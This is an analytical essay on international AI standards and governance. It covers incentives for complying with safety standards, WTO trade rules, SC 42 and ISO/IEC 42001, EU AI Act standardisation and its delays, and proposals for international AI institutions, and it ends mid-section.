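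Suppose two companies must choose a format in which their AI systems exchange messages. Each gets a payoff of 3 if they choose the same format and 0 if they don't. This is a coordination game. Once both use the same format, neither gains by switching alone, so nobody has to police the agreement.

Two companies that would both prefer any shared format to none may still fight over which one to use. If format A is worth 4 to the first company and 2 to the second, and format B is worth the reverse, each will push for its own. Companies fought this way over the 5G mobile phone standard because those whose patents became part of it could earn large fees. By one estimate, the American company Qualcomm held about 15% of the patents, and Chinese companies, led by Huawei, held about 10%.

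Now suppose that two developers can either follow a costly safety standard or ignore it. The table gives the payoff to one of them.

| This developer's choice | If the other complies | If the other ignores the standard |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Comply | 3 | 0 |
| Ignore the standard | 5 | 1 |
| Comply, with a certificate worth 2.5 | 5.5 | 2.5 |

Without the certificate, the two developers face a prisoner's dilemma. Each scores higher by ignoring the standard, whether the other complies (5 instead of 3) or not (1 instead of 0). Both therefore ignore it and score 1, although both would score 3 if they complied.

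A certificate can change this if it brings a benefit *b* that only compliant developers receive, such as contracts or cheaper insurance. Complying is better against a compliant rival if 3 + *b* > 5, and against a non-compliant one if *b* > 1. A benefit above 2 makes compliance the better choice in both cases. If the benefit is between 1 and 2, each developer wants to comply only if the other doesn't, so adoption may stop at half of the industry.

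This assumes that nobody can get the certificate without complying. Suppose a developer can cheat, and auditors catch cheats with probability *q* and withdraw the certificate, which is worth *b*. A cheat facing a compliant rival expects 5 + (1 − *q*)*b*, while an honest developer gets 3 + *b*. Honesty gives the higher expected payoff only if *qb* > 2. If the certificate were worth 2.5, auditors would have to catch more than 80% of cheats, and if it were worth 4, more than half. Self-certification, which Cihon describes as common, therefore needs a regulator that investigates and punishes false claims.

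### How voluntary standards gain force

#### Trade rules

The WTO's *Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade* requires a government that regulates a product to use relevant international standards as a basis for its rules, unless they would be an ineffective or inappropriate way to achieve its goals. If a rule matches an international standard and serves a purpose such as safety or national security, WTO judges presume that it is not an unnecessary obstacle to trade, though a challenger can try to prove otherwise.

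The best-known test was a dispute over sardines. European rules prevented Peruvian exporters from selling their fish as "sardines", so Peru complained to the WTO in 2001, citing an international food standard that covered the Peruvian species (WTO's *Technical barriers to trade*), and won the following year. In a set of teaching questions, the Jean Monnet Program (2006) identifies this as the first case in which the WTO's appeals body ruled on the substance of the Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade, and asks whether the ruling made such standards binding in practice.

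International standards are not quite binding, because the TBT Agreement lets governments depart from them in several ways. Wijkström and McDaniels (2013) explain in *International standards and the WTO TBT Agreement* that a government can argue that it wants a different level of protection or that a standard isn't relevant. It can also use the standard as a starting point without copying it word for word. Developing countries have further leeway.

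Two disputes over technical standards resemble likely arguments about AI. In one, the United States and the European Union objected when China required mobile phones with Wi-Fi to also support WAPI, a Chinese standard. China replied that the international standard alone was not secure enough. In the other, several countries complained that American rules for carrying lithium batteries by air were stricter than the international ones. The United States answered that it wanted better protection against fire and that the international aviation body had ignored some of the scientific evidence.

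Cihon lists the small number of successfully resolved disputes as a weakness of the agreement, citing 2015 figures that show some 25,000 notices of national measures, 473 formal concerns and only 6 disputes. But few disputes could also mean that governments settle their differences earlier. Holzer (2018), in *Addressing Tensions and Avoiding Disputes*, found that most concerns disappear from the WTO committee's agenda without becoming disputes. A concern can disappear because one side gave way or because the other gave up, so this finding doesn't show that the agreement works well either. The breakdown of the WTO's appeals body has since weakened the threat of a formal dispute.

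More importantly for AI, the agreement covers products and their related processes, but not services. Scholars disagree about whether software sold without a physical product counts as a product, and much AI reaches customers as an online service. The agreement also clearly doesn't cover basic research, where Cihon most wanted safety standards.

The trade agreement does not require countries to regulate AI, but a country with strict rules may have to defend them if the international standard is weaker. Trade law therefore pushes countries that already regulate toward the same standard. It does much less to prevent a race to the bottom, because a country can compete by not regulating at all.

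#### Laws, purchasing and supply chains

National law is the most direct way to make a standard compulsory. Cihon lists Brazil, China, India, Singapore and South Korea among the countries whose regulations refer to international standards. Nuclear regulators also refer to an IEC standard for power plant control systems. A treaty can also make standards compulsory, as the main convention on safety at sea does with ISO product standards.

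The trade-barriers agreement leaves public procurement, or purchases by governments, to a separate WTO agreement. Only some WTO members have joined that agreement, which encourages them to use international standards. EU governments must use European or international standards for their purchases where they exist. At the American defense department, managers decide whether to use each standard. If they choose one, they cite it in the request for bids, write it into the contract and check whether the supplier complied. They can also remove parts that don't suit the project, so two suppliers under the same standard may have different obligations.

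Multinational companies can spread standards without any government. They may require suppliers in many countries to follow one standard so that parts and services are easier to combine. A company that must meet strict rules in one large market may also find it cheaper to meet them everywhere. It then has a reason to lobby for similar rules elsewhere, so that local competitors face the same costs. Cihon gives the example of DuPont, a chemical company that supported a global ban on ozone-depleting chemicals after the United States regulated them.

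Each of these routes requires someone to act first. DuPont changed its position because a government had already acted, and suppliers comply because a customer insists. Cihon describes a way to amplify demand for safety, which is useful only where some demand already exists.

### What the certificates show

Cihon cites certificates from independent auditors as evidence that standards can spread widely. In 2017, companies held nearly 40,000 certificates for the information security standard in 159 countries, and more than 360,000 for the environmental standard, ISO 14001, in 171 countries. Certifying a single facility for ISO 14001 could cost $100,000 or more.

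Since companies paid such sums, the benefit of a certificate must have exceeded the cost for many of them. One benefit was a better reputation with environmental regulators. Cihon adds that the standard reached middling companies that did not market themselves as green, which suggests that it did more than reward companies that were already the cleanest.

The number of countries with certified organizations can overstate how widely a standard is used, because a country counts as soon as one organization there has a certificate. Certificate counts also don't measure changes in pollution or data breaches. An environmental management standard such as ISO 14001 requires a company to set goals, assign responsibilities and check its progress, but doesn't limit how much it may pollute, so two certified factories can have very different emissions. Cihon concedes that ISO 14001 has not solved the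 larger environmental problems, and says that people should expect similarly partial success from AI standards.

### Why market pressure would not make research safe

Customers can ask for evidence that a product works safely, and can buy elsewhere if the evidence is poor. They have much less reason to ask how a laboratory ran an experiment two years before the product existed, and the people at risk from that experiment may not be customers at all. Cihon's general rule is that the further an activity is from an ordinary sale, the harder it is to create incentives for a standard without outside pressure. In the payoff example, the certificate for safe research would be worth almost nothing to developers, so they would ignore the standard.

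By contrast, he expected standards for self-driving cars to appear without special help, because no government or carmaker wants cars that endanger its own citizens or customers. Safety standards for industrial processes have many precedents, but he knew of no precedent for standards on how scientists conduct fundamental research.

The laboratories that worried most about advanced AI were also largely absent from the committees. Of the leading ones, only Google and Microsoft belonged to the American group that feeds into SC 42, and none belonged to its British equivalent. Cihon thought that they had two of the four things that influence requires, expertise and money. They lacked up-to-date information about the committees and knowledge of how to work in them. He therefore asked laboratories and researchers to do the following:

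- *Learn the procedures and join.* Researchers should enter their national committees and seek places in the working groups that write drafts. International associations such as the Partnership on AI, which leading AI companies founded, could become liaisons. These cannot vote, but they can propose standards, comment on drafts and nominate experts.
- *Write standards elsewhere and transfer them.* The C programming language began at Bell Laboratories and the PDF format at Adobe, and both later became ISO standards. A fast-track procedure had already turned more than a hundred outside specifications into standards.
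- *Work out what the standards should contain, and how to spread them.* For each standard, researchers should identify who might adopt it first and which laws, contracts or other pressures would carry it further.
- *Use standards to change habits.* For example, a software package could ask a researcher to record the risks of a model, and plans to reduce them, before training could begin.

One of the two initial standards Cihon outlined would require researchers to complete a checklist before a project, describing exactly what the system should do, how they have made it robust and how they will monitor and control it. Later versions could define levels of risk, set precautions for each level and require outside certification. Auditors might monitor the use of large amounts of computing hardware in real time.

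The other standard would measure AI capabilities the same way everywhere. ISO had published comparable standards for measuring greenhouse gas emissions, which support the Paris Agreement without setting any country's target. Governments could likewise refer to a shared measure of AI capabilities if they later negotiated limits. Cihon warned that the research needed to design such a measure would have to come first.

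The measurement standard is more realistic than the checklist, because developers and governments both gain from comparable results. The checklist would help careful researchers who might forget a step, but a laboratory in a hurry could fill it in without changing its plans. To prevent this, someone would need access to the laboratory and the power to withhold something it wanted. Standards bodies have neither, so for the most dangerous research Cihon's proposal still depends on governments or powerful customers.

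### Are the committees neutral?

The political scientists Tim Büthe and Walter Mattli argued in *The New Global Rulers* (2011) that standards are political even when everyone argues on technical grounds. Several versions of a standard may be technically sound, and each will favor different companies and countries. Those who can follow the work closely and send people who know the procedures tend to win. Membership of the American committee cost between a few hundred and several thousand dollars a year, so the larger expense is skilled staff's time.

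To promote its Open XML document format, Microsoft placed its experts on several national committees, which then influenced the discussion at ISO. The joint committees give each country one vote, but this is weak protection against a company with staff in dozens of countries. IEEE's rule against dominance deals with the problem more directly by combining a company's votes, but this doesn't reduce the influence the company gains by writing the first draft.

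Later work supports the objection. *The Politics of International Standardization*, a dissertation based on a new database of ISO's work, finds that political, economic and strategic factors drive standard-setting. *Standards Development Organisations in an era of strategic competition* recommends reforms to help all countries and groups contribute, but warns against changes that could paralyze standards bodies or leave them open to capture.

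Cihon largely accepts the point about politics and makes it a reason to take part. He has several replies:

- Participants must give technical reasons, so a single well-informed researcher can have real influence.
- When one government tries to shape a standard, others have a reason to join in, which should balance the result.
- Smaller companies can also succeed. Before ISO approved Microsoft's format, it had approved a rival one from a consortium of smaller firms.
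- A common standard leaves everyone better off, even if some gain more than others.

The last reply works for network standards but is less convincing for safety, because a weak standard could leave the public worse off if governments adopted it in place of a stricter law. The balance among governments also does little for people whom no delegation represents well. ISO/IEC JTC 1's own *JTC 1 Consumer Engagement* (2025) argues for including consumers, on the grounds that standards based on a consensus of all affected parties would be more useful in the market. Cihon's main remedy, more participation by leading AI laboratories, would improve the committees' expertise but could also widen large companies' existing advantage.

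### Who decides questions of value?

Expertise is also a doubtful basis for some of the decisions in AI standards. An engineer can measure how often a hiring system wrongly rejects applicants from different groups, but has no special authority to say how large a difference is acceptable. Cihon says people regard standards as legitimate because they reflect expert opinion. That may be true of the Wi-Fi standard, but anyone who thinks legitimacy requires some democracy will want elected governments to decide questions about fairness or acceptable risk.

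The procedures of the standards bodies are poorly suited to such questions. IEEE SA does not allow appeals against a standard on ethical grounds alone, although IEEE has a series of standards on the ethics of AI. ISO/IEC tells committees to allow for permanent differences between countries, such as climate or mains voltage, but it treats differences in legislation and social conditions as temporary and expects them to shrink. Countries that disagree about facial recognition may not see their laws as a temporary obstacle to a common market.

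Cihon replies that standards bodies have wider reach and more legitimacy than closed self-regulation by companies, and that many AI policies will have to reflect national circumstances anyway. The comparison with self-regulation is fair, because IEEE's meetings are open and every country that takes part in SC 42 has a vote. But the more widely trade rules and procurement spread a standard, the less room each country has to differ from it. Wijkström and McDaniels describe the same difficulty in trade. If people in different countries want different levels of protection, no single standard can match what all of them want.

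Experts could standardize how to measure a hiring system's errors, while governments set the acceptable error rate. This would leave the most obviously political choice to people whom voters can remove. The experts would still make value judgments when choosing which errors to count and which groups to compare. Legislators would therefore need to examine the method before writing it into law, and many would need independent experts to help.

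## Have international AI standards done what was hoped of them?

When Cihon argued for standards in April 2019, SC 42 was a year old. Its most relevant working group was drafting three technical reports, on bias, the robustness of neural networks and trustworthiness in general. Cihon expected SC 42 to matter more in the long run than other standards bodies. He also hoped that governments would give its standards force, that leading laboratories would help write them, and that shared rules would build some trust between rivals. More than seven years later, the record is long enough to check each of these predictions and hopes.

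### SC 42's output

SC 42 became the main venue for AI standards among formal international committees. According to ISO, it had published 6 documents by December 2020 and was working on 22 more. By June 2026, ISO listed 43 published documents and 49 in progress. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) calls the committee the most active and best established in international AI standards. The IEEE, the ITU, the OECD and the European Commission all have liaison status with it (ISO's committee page lists 26 such organizations in the top category), so even potential competitors follow its work.

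Its documents are mostly modest. Many are vocabularies, overviews or guidance on data quality, though some deal with controllability, impact assessment and functional safety (reducing the risks of operating equipment to a tolerable level). No title on the list refers to research safety, where Cihon most wanted standards. He also proposed a shared measure of AI capabilities, and the closest document to that is a framework for characterizing AI methods and capabilities. It seems to have begun as a taxonomy, which members agreed to put to a vote in April 2023, and it was still a draft three years later.

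Work on the newest systems has barely started. In June 2026, SC 42 had registered projects on red teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses) and on what data to include in AI incident reports, but neither had reached the stage where member countries comment on a draft. The same was true of 23 of the 49 unfinished documents. The committee's basic terminology standard dates from 2022, and the amendment to it on generative AI was still unfinished three and a half years after ChatGPT came out.

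### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate proves

SC 42's best-known standard is ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023. ISO's *Shaping the future through standards* describes it as the first global standard on AI management systems. A management system is the set of policies, responsibilities and checks that an organization uses to run part of its work. According to KPMG (2025), an AI management system helps an organization decide who is responsible for AI, assess the risks, manage data quality and monitor its systems throughout their lives. The standard also requires internal audits and a process for correcting faults. It lists 38 controls, and an organization may leave out any control if it can justify doing so.

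A certificate shows that an outside auditor found that a company's management system met the standard, not that any particular AI system is safe. Suppose two companies sell software that ranks job applicants. One decides to tolerate wrongly rejecting 1% of good candidates, and the other tolerates 10%. If both record the decision, put a manager in charge of it and review it regularly, an auditor could certify both.

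The certification vendor AI CERTs reports that Amazon's cloud business, Google Cloud and Microsoft announced certificates within four months of one another, starting in late 2024, and that Anthropic and dozens of smaller companies followed. Certificates typically last three years, with a check every year, and a developer can release several new models between checks. ISO (2025) published the specific requirements for bodies that certify AI management systems only in July 2025, so the first auditors worked without them.

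There is no good count of how many organizations hold a 42001 certificate. ISO's annual survey is the usual source, but GlobalSTD's *ISO Survey 2024* (2025) shows that the 2024 edition covers 16 standards and leaves out 42001. The survey counts 96,709 certificates for information security and 676,232 for environmental management, the two standards Cihon held up as models. These totals are uncertain, since the count for the quality management standard rose by 76% in a single year, probably because ISO changed how it collects the data. Still, judging by AI CERTs' "dozens", 42001 probably has far fewer certificates than either of Cihon's models.

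### The IEEE ethics series

In January 2019 the IEEE was ahead of SC 42, with 14 numbered projects on the ethics of AI. It has since finished several of them, including a process for addressing ethical concerns during design (2021), measures of transparency (2021) and methods for dealing with algorithmic bias (2024). Cihon singled out a project on fail-safe design as important for anyone interested in the long-term development of AI. The IEEE's request to start it dates from July 2017, and the standard is dated 2024.

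ISO and IEC adopted the design process as a joint standard in 2022, so Cihon's recommended route of writing a standard elsewhere and then transferring it has worked at least once. He was also right that IEEE standards would have fewer ways to gain legal force. The EU, for example, gives special legal status only to standards from three European organizations, so an IEEE standard can get that status only if one of them adopts it.

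### How the EU gives standards legal force

The EU's AI Act contains the clearest test of whether law can make voluntary standards matter. It imposes duties on companies that provide "high-risk" AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. The duties are broad, so the Act relies on standards to fill in the details:

1. The Commission asks two European standards organizations, CEN and CENELEC, which have a joint committee on AI, to write standards for the Act's requirements.
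2. Their experts draft the standards, and national standards bodies comment and vote.
3. The Commission reviews each result. If it is satisfied, it publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal, as it explained to the EU's ombudsman.
4. From then on, authorities presume that a system that meets the standard also meets the legal requirements the standard covers (European Commission).

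A company may ignore the standard, but it then has to show another way that it complies with the law. Most companies will probably prefer the standard, which makes the committee's choices matter almost as much as the legislators'.

The Commission first asked for these standards in May 2023 and wanted them by the end of April 2025. The first, EN 18286, came out in July 2026 (CEN-CENELEC, *EN 18286 in the Spotlight*, 2026). From 14 October, following it created a presumption of compliance, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*.

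EN 18286 covers quality management, the subject of Article 17 of the Act. Articles 9 to 15 set the requirements for the AI systems themselves, on subjects such as risk management, data, human oversight and accuracy. The European standard for risk management was still a draft for comment in May 2026 (CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026)). So three years after the request, companies had a finished European standard for organizing their quality checks, but not for deciding which risks were acceptable.

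The committee took 38 months from request to publication, which was not unusually slow, since Cihon had said that a standard normally takes up to four years. The Commission had allowed 23 months. The committee has more than 300 experts from over 20 countries, according to ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), and for the first year they worked from a draft law, because the EU did not publish the final Act until July 2024.

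### How late standards delayed the law

Legislators responded by postponing the duties. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), often called the Digital Omnibus on AI, gives late standards as one reason complying had become harder than expected. National governments had also been slow to set up the bodies that assess AI systems. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before many of the high-risk duties were due to apply (White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*). Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* gives both new dates.

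| High-risk AI system | Original date | Current date | Delay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stand-alone, such as software that screens job applicants | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | 16 months |
| Built into a regulated product, such as a medical device | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | 12 months |

In November 2025 the European Commission had proposed linking the start of the duties to the availability of standards or other support tools. This would have spared companies from having to comply without guidance. But companies also sit on the committees that write the standards, so a company that disliked the duties could have gained by delaying the drafting. Fixed dates remove most of this incentive, but the duties may take effect before the standards are ready.

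Cihon had described law as giving standards force. In Europe, the law also depended on standards, and a shortage of them weakened it, at least for a time. The amendment nevertheless calls for the Commission to request further standards, "without undue delay", for products covered by both the AI Act and older safety laws.

The Commission proposed in October 2026 to make European standard-setting faster and to give smaller companies more of a voice (EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026)). These goals may conflict, since more participants usually means more comments to resolve. A month later, after an inquiry into how transparent and inclusive the making of the AI standards is, the European ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission for more transparency (European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development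 of EU standards for AI* (2026)).

European law has done less for international coordination than Cihon hoped. Smith, who has led one of SC 42's joint groups, calls EN 18286 a "home-grown" European text in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*. ISO/IEC 42001 already existed, but it lets each organization set its own objectives, whereas the Act requires particular protections for the public. The European committee shares some work with SC 42, notably a standard on AI system logs. Smith notes that the purely European text overtook this joint standard in the process leading to a vote.

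### Have the laboratories joined in?

Cihon asked the Partnership on AI to become a liaison of SC 42, and it has. So has MLCommons, an industry group that runs AI benchmarks. It is harder to tell whether the leading laboratories now help write the standards, because companies take part through national delegations and ISO keeps SC 42's working documents behind a login. The certificates show that some developers are willing to follow a standard, which takes much less technical commitment than writing one.

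The laboratories have put more visible effort into their own safety frameworks, which are faster to produce than international standards. Anthropic published one in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published theirs by May 2024. In each, the developer describes which capabilities would be dangerous, how it will test for them and what safeguards it will then apply. The frameworks address the most advanced models directly, which SC 42's standards do not, but a company can weaken its own framework without anyone else's consent.

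The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI turned this kind of document into something closer to a rule. Independent experts wrote the code in about nine months, finishing in July 2025. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed it, and Meta refused. Signatories whose models pose "systemic" risks must write a safety and security framework. According to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), each must also assign four responsibilities:

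- overseeing risk
- owning it
- supporting and monitoring the work of managing it
- providing assurance that this work is adequate

The company has to give the people responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power, and encourage a healthy attitude to risk.

Much of this resembles 42001, and the code also leaves developers a good deal of discretion. But signatories use the code, unlike 42001, to show that they meet binding duties, which the Commission and national authorities began enforcing in August 2026 (EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026)). The code came out quickly but was less clear as a result. The Commission's report on the four responsibilities followed 15 months later and focuses on them because companies most needed clarification there.

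### Could safety institutes supply the standards?

Government AI safety institutes could in principle give the standards committees two things they lack, experience testing advanced models and greater independence from company interests. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* proposes three groups the institutes could work in and rates each one.

| Who would write the standards | Responsiveness | Legitimacy | Expertise | Example of a suitable standard |
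| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The 11 original signatories of the 2024 Seoul Declaration | High | Low | High | Safety thresholds for advanced models |
| The United States and China, possibly with the other signatories | Medium | Medium | High | Plans for responding to incidents |
| A broad membership like SC 42's | Low | High | Low | Shared methods for interpreting models |

The paper suggests using all three at once, with the institutes keeping the work consistent. Its ratings are judgments, but there are reasons for SC 42's low marks. The committee waits for its members to propose projects, and ISO typically revises standards only every five years. ISO and IEC also charge for most of their standards, which limits who can use them, but in 2023 SC 42 supported a request to make its terminology standard free.

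The proposal for safety thresholds is questionable. A threshold sets how much danger is acceptable, which is the most political choice on the list, yet the paper assigns it to like-minded countries, the group it rates lowest for legitimacy. The paper argues that these countries can agree because they have a similar appetite for risk, but the models that passed would also affect countries outside the group.

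There was little sign of such a pipeline by mid-2026. SC 42's liaisons included the European Commission, whose AI Office does similar work to the institutes, but none of the institutes. In June 2026, SC 42's red-teaming project still had no first draft. The institutes' network finished its guidance on evaluating models the next month. That guidance would be an obvious starting point for the draft, and the institutes could offer it through their national standards bodies without a rule change.

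### Rivals on the same committee

Before Cihon's report, the American and Chinese governments had both said they wanted international AI standards. A Chinese government institute called for universal ones in 2018, and an American executive order in early 2019 made leadership in technical standards a priority. The two countries have kept working together in SC 42, which in November 2024 had an American chair and a Chinese expert leading one of its five main working groups (ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2024)). China, Russia and the United States were among the 25 participating members listed for the parent committee's meeting in São Paulo in May 2026 (ISO/IEC JTC 1). Few other AI forums have kept all three countries working on shared texts.

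Cihon hoped that public commitments to standards would reassure rival laboratories, but an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate reveals very little about how a company trains or tests a model, so rivals have no strong reason to trust the company or slow down. Governments can also cooperate on vocabulary and data quality while still racing each other to develop AI.

Participants in standards negotiations have motives to shape the texts. In *Negotiating technical standards for artificial intelligence*, Hogeveen, Basu and colleagues (2024) write that the United States and China are competing for a technological edge, companies want their own practices or patents to become the standard, and other participants are protecting their markets or societies. Cihon had earlier noted claims that China made its national standards in fields such as cloud computing differ from international ones to help domestic companies.

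There is little direct evidence that anyone has blocked or weakened an AI standard. The best-documented conflicts are at the ITU, where complaints about poor or politically motivated proposals led some major American companies to drop out. SC 42 seems to have avoided a similar public break, perhaps because its subjects are less contentious or because no country has a veto. But its drafts and comments are closed to the public, so outsiders might not notice if a delegation had removed a requirement.

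### Speed, reach and strictness

The time it took to produce each document says a good deal about why governments and companies turned to substitutes.

| Document | Start | Finish | Time taken | What backs it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IEEE standard on fail-safe design | July 2017 | 2024 | About 7 years | Voluntary adoption |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | October 2020 | December 2023 | 38 months | Customers who ask for a certificate |
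| EN 18286 | May 2023 | July 2026 | 38 months | Presumed compliance with EU law |
| Safety institutes' evaluation guidance | November 2024 | July 2026 | 20 months | Voluntary adoption |
| EU code of practice | September 2024 | July 2025 | 9 months | Binding duties in the AI Act |

The European code was completed the fastest and is among the strictest of these documents, although the treaty negotiations might lead one to expect faster agreements to be weaker. It had a legal deadline and did not need a vote of national standards bodies. Its reach is narrower, however, because it matters only to developers that want to offer their models in Europe. ISO/IEC 42001 can spread to any country and any kind of organization, partly because it lets each organization decide how much risk to accept.

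European standards could eventually be both detailed and backed by law, though only within the EU at first. The next deadline is 2 December 2027, when the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems begin to apply. If the standard for risk management is not ready well before then, companies will have to work out the requirements for themselves or persuade legislators to postpone the duties again.

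## Which tasks could one central body take on, and in what form?

Standards committees can write rules for AI, but they can't inspect a data center, respond to an accident or run a laboratory. Cihon and colleagues did not design a central body that could do such work, but other researchers have. One proposed body would mainly discuss policy and write standards, while another could stop a company from training a model.

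### Is AI one subject?

In 2016 a Stanford University panel of AI researchers called it misguided to regulate AI in general, because AI has no clear definition and its risks differ greatly between fields. The same techniques can help read X-rays, rank job applicants and steer missiles, but doctors understand the dangers in the first case, labor lawyers in the second and military officers in the third. A regulator of all AI would have to hire all these experts, or depend on the health, labor and arms control bodies that already employ them.

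Cihon and colleagues reply that a central body could take a smaller set of linked issues. There are at least three ways to choose the set:

- *By use:* The body could cover only military AI, for instance. Governments already treat it separately. WAICO and the UN's scientific panel deal with civilian AI, while Vestner and Cleobury (2026), in *AI in the Military Domain*, discuss a new UN forum for military uses. But the same model can write software for a bank or an army. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, warned in November that the line between civilian and military uses is blurring, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).
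- *By capability:* The body could cover the most advanced models, whatever people use them for. Few companies build such models, but today's most advanced model may be ordinary in two years, so the body would have to keep moving the line.
- *By input:* The body could cover large-scale computing. Many experts consider this the most governable part of AI because officials can trace and count chips and only a few companies make them, as AI Frontiers' *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* explains. Officials could count chips without agreeing on what AI is, but they would miss harm from small systems, such as a biased hiring tool.

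*Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024) compares AI with four earlier technologies to work out what governance suits different kinds of AI. A broad international structure like the one for nuclear technology may suit AI that could cause serious and widespread harm, is expensive to acquire and use, and depends on physical assets that inspectors can monitor. Low-risk AI could have looser governance like the internet's. Genetic engineering is the better comparison for AI that is dangerous but easy to obtain.

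The same model can move between these categories. Training it may be very expensive and require a huge data center, but once somebody publishes or steals the finished model, others can run copies on much less hardware. A central body for advanced AI would therefore have to act mostly before and during training. The Stanford panel's objection is a good reason not to create a regulator for everything called AI, but it is a weak argument against a body that covers only large training runs.

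### Six tasks

In 2023, Matthijs Maas and José Jaime Villalobos reviewed proposals for international AI institutions and sorted them into seven models. Two of these, building political consensus and coordinating policy, concern rules, so combining them leaves six tasks.

| Task | What the body would do | A comparable arrangement in another field |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scientific assessment | Summarize the evidence on what AI can do and what could go wrong | The UN's climate panel |
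| Rule-setting | Write common rules, or help governments align their own | The International Civil Aviation Organization |
| Inspection | Check whether countries or companies follow the rules | The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) |
| Emergency response | Pass on warnings and organize help after a serious incident | The 1986 convention on early notification of nuclear accidents |
| Joint research | Pool money, researchers and computing power | CERN, the European particle physics laboratory |
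| Sharing of benefits | Give poorer countries access to AI, computing power and training | Gavi, which helps poorer countries get vaccines |

### From a discussion forum to a research laboratory

In 2018, the legal scholar Olivia Erdélyi and the computer scientist Judy Goldsmith made one of the earliest proposals, for an International Artificial Intelligence Organization where governments, companies and academics would discuss policy and write standards. They argue that one country's AI rules affect people in others, so rules that countries write separately tend to conflict. In Maas and Villalobos's terms, the organization's main task would be rule-setting.

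In a later version, *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2020), Erdélyi and Goldsmith accept that governments could repurpose an existing organization instead, because the OECD, UNESCO and others had since started work on AI. They distinguish hard law, which consists of binding, precise rules that a third party interprets and enforces, from soft law, which lacks at least one of these features. They let the participants decide whether rules should be binding, so a government might be able to ignore the organization without penalty.

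The 2019 submission to the UN by Luke Kemp and colleagues proposed dividing the work among three specialized agencies. A coordinator would bring existing rules together and encourage new treaties. An intergovernmental panel would measure and forecast progress in AI. A UN research organization would build AI for public purposes and study how to make it safer. The UN has since created a scientific panel, but no equivalent of the research organization. None of the three would have had inspectors, so the proposal dealt more with how countries could learn and plan together than with how to respond when one breaks a rule.

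In 2023, Lewis Ho and colleagues described four possible institutions in *International Institutions for Advanced AI* and identified a major difficulty for each:

- A *Commission on Frontier AI* would build expert consensus on opportunities and risks. But there is little settled science on the most extreme risks, and governments might politicize the work.
- An *Advanced AI Governance Organization* would set standards, help governments apply them and perhaps monitor compliance. It would have to persuade the important countries to join and keep up with the technology.
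- A *Frontier AI Collaborative* would develop or buy advanced AI and distribute it to countries that lack it. It might also spread dangerous capabilities.
- An *AI Safety Project* would give leading researchers large amounts of computing power and access to advanced models. Companies might refuse that access, and the project could draw safety researchers away from the companies that most need them.

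These tasks can conflict if one organization has several of them. A distributor of AI wants many countries to have it, while an inspector may want to deny them some of it. The IAEA has both roles for nuclear technology. Vermeer thinks that Atoms for Peace, the American program of the 1950s that promoted civilian nuclear technology, probably sped up the spread of nuclear weapons, but also notes that it produced important parts of the system that now restrains them. It could do both partly because access to civilian technology gave countries a reason to accept inspections.

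### Certifying countries, with trade penalties

Robert Trager and colleagues made the most detailed proposal on enforcement in 2023. They also call their body an International AI Organization, but it would do much more than Erdélyi and Goldsmith's. It would certify countries rather than companies, much as the International Civil Aviation Organization audits how governments oversee their airlines:

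1. The organization sets minimum standards for how a country regulates civilian AI.
2. Its auditors examine the country's laws and regulators, and it certifies the country if they meet the standards.
3. Certified countries ban imports of products that contain AI from uncertified countries, or whose suppliers used such AI.
4. They may also refuse to sell AI chips and other specialized inputs to uncertified countries.
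5. The organization can make these bans a condition of certification. A country that keeps trading with an outsider then risks losing its own certificate.

An invented example shows how the import ban could persuade countries to join. Three countries, A, B and C, have not yet joined. Each makes a yearly profit of 10 from products that involve AI, sells them on one world market and accounts for 15% of that market's purchases. Meeting the standards would cost A 1.5 a year, B 3, and C, a leading developer, 6. A country that stays out loses the profit on its sales to certified countries, so it joins if that loss exceeds its cost of meeting the standards.

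If the founding members account for 20% of the market, an outsider loses 2 a year. A joins, which raises the certified share to 35% and the loss to 3.5. B then joins, and the loss rises to 5. But C would have to pay 6 to comply, so it stays out.

| Invented case | Who joins | Certified share at the end |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Founders have 20% of the market | A, then B | 50% |
| Founders have 35% | A and B, then C | 80% |
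| Founders have 35%, but outsiders recover half of their lost profits elsewhere | A | 50% |

A slightly larger founding group can therefore bring in a leading developer that a smaller one could not. But the example ignores that members lose access to the outsiders' products. If C makes the best AI, its customers may need C more than C needs them. The United States and China are both in a position like C's. Withholding chips puts more pressure on most countries than refusing their products does, but it would work poorly against the United States, which has great influence over who can buy the most advanced chips.

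Customs officers would also have trouble enforcing the ban. They can't tell by inspecting a car which country's AI helped design its brakes, so importers would need records from every supplier. Excluded countries could also complain to the WTO. The shrimp case suggests that judges might accept such a ban if members applied it evenly, but a country that lost could now stall the ruling by appealing, because the WTO's appeals body has no judges. Trager and colleagues' proposal is still the most promising of these designs for enforcement, because it doesn't depend on a world police force and gives governments a reason to join before anyone has broken a rule.

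Countries could also regulate companies without creating an international organization. In *Statement*, Aguirre (2026) urges every country to license AI systems and shut out companies that fail basic safety requirements. Aguirre was writing for the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns against dangerous AI. These safety rules would not shut out careful companies just because they are based in badly regulated countries. But a small country acting alone might lose access to a useful model without changing how anyone builds it.

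### What nuclear inspectors count

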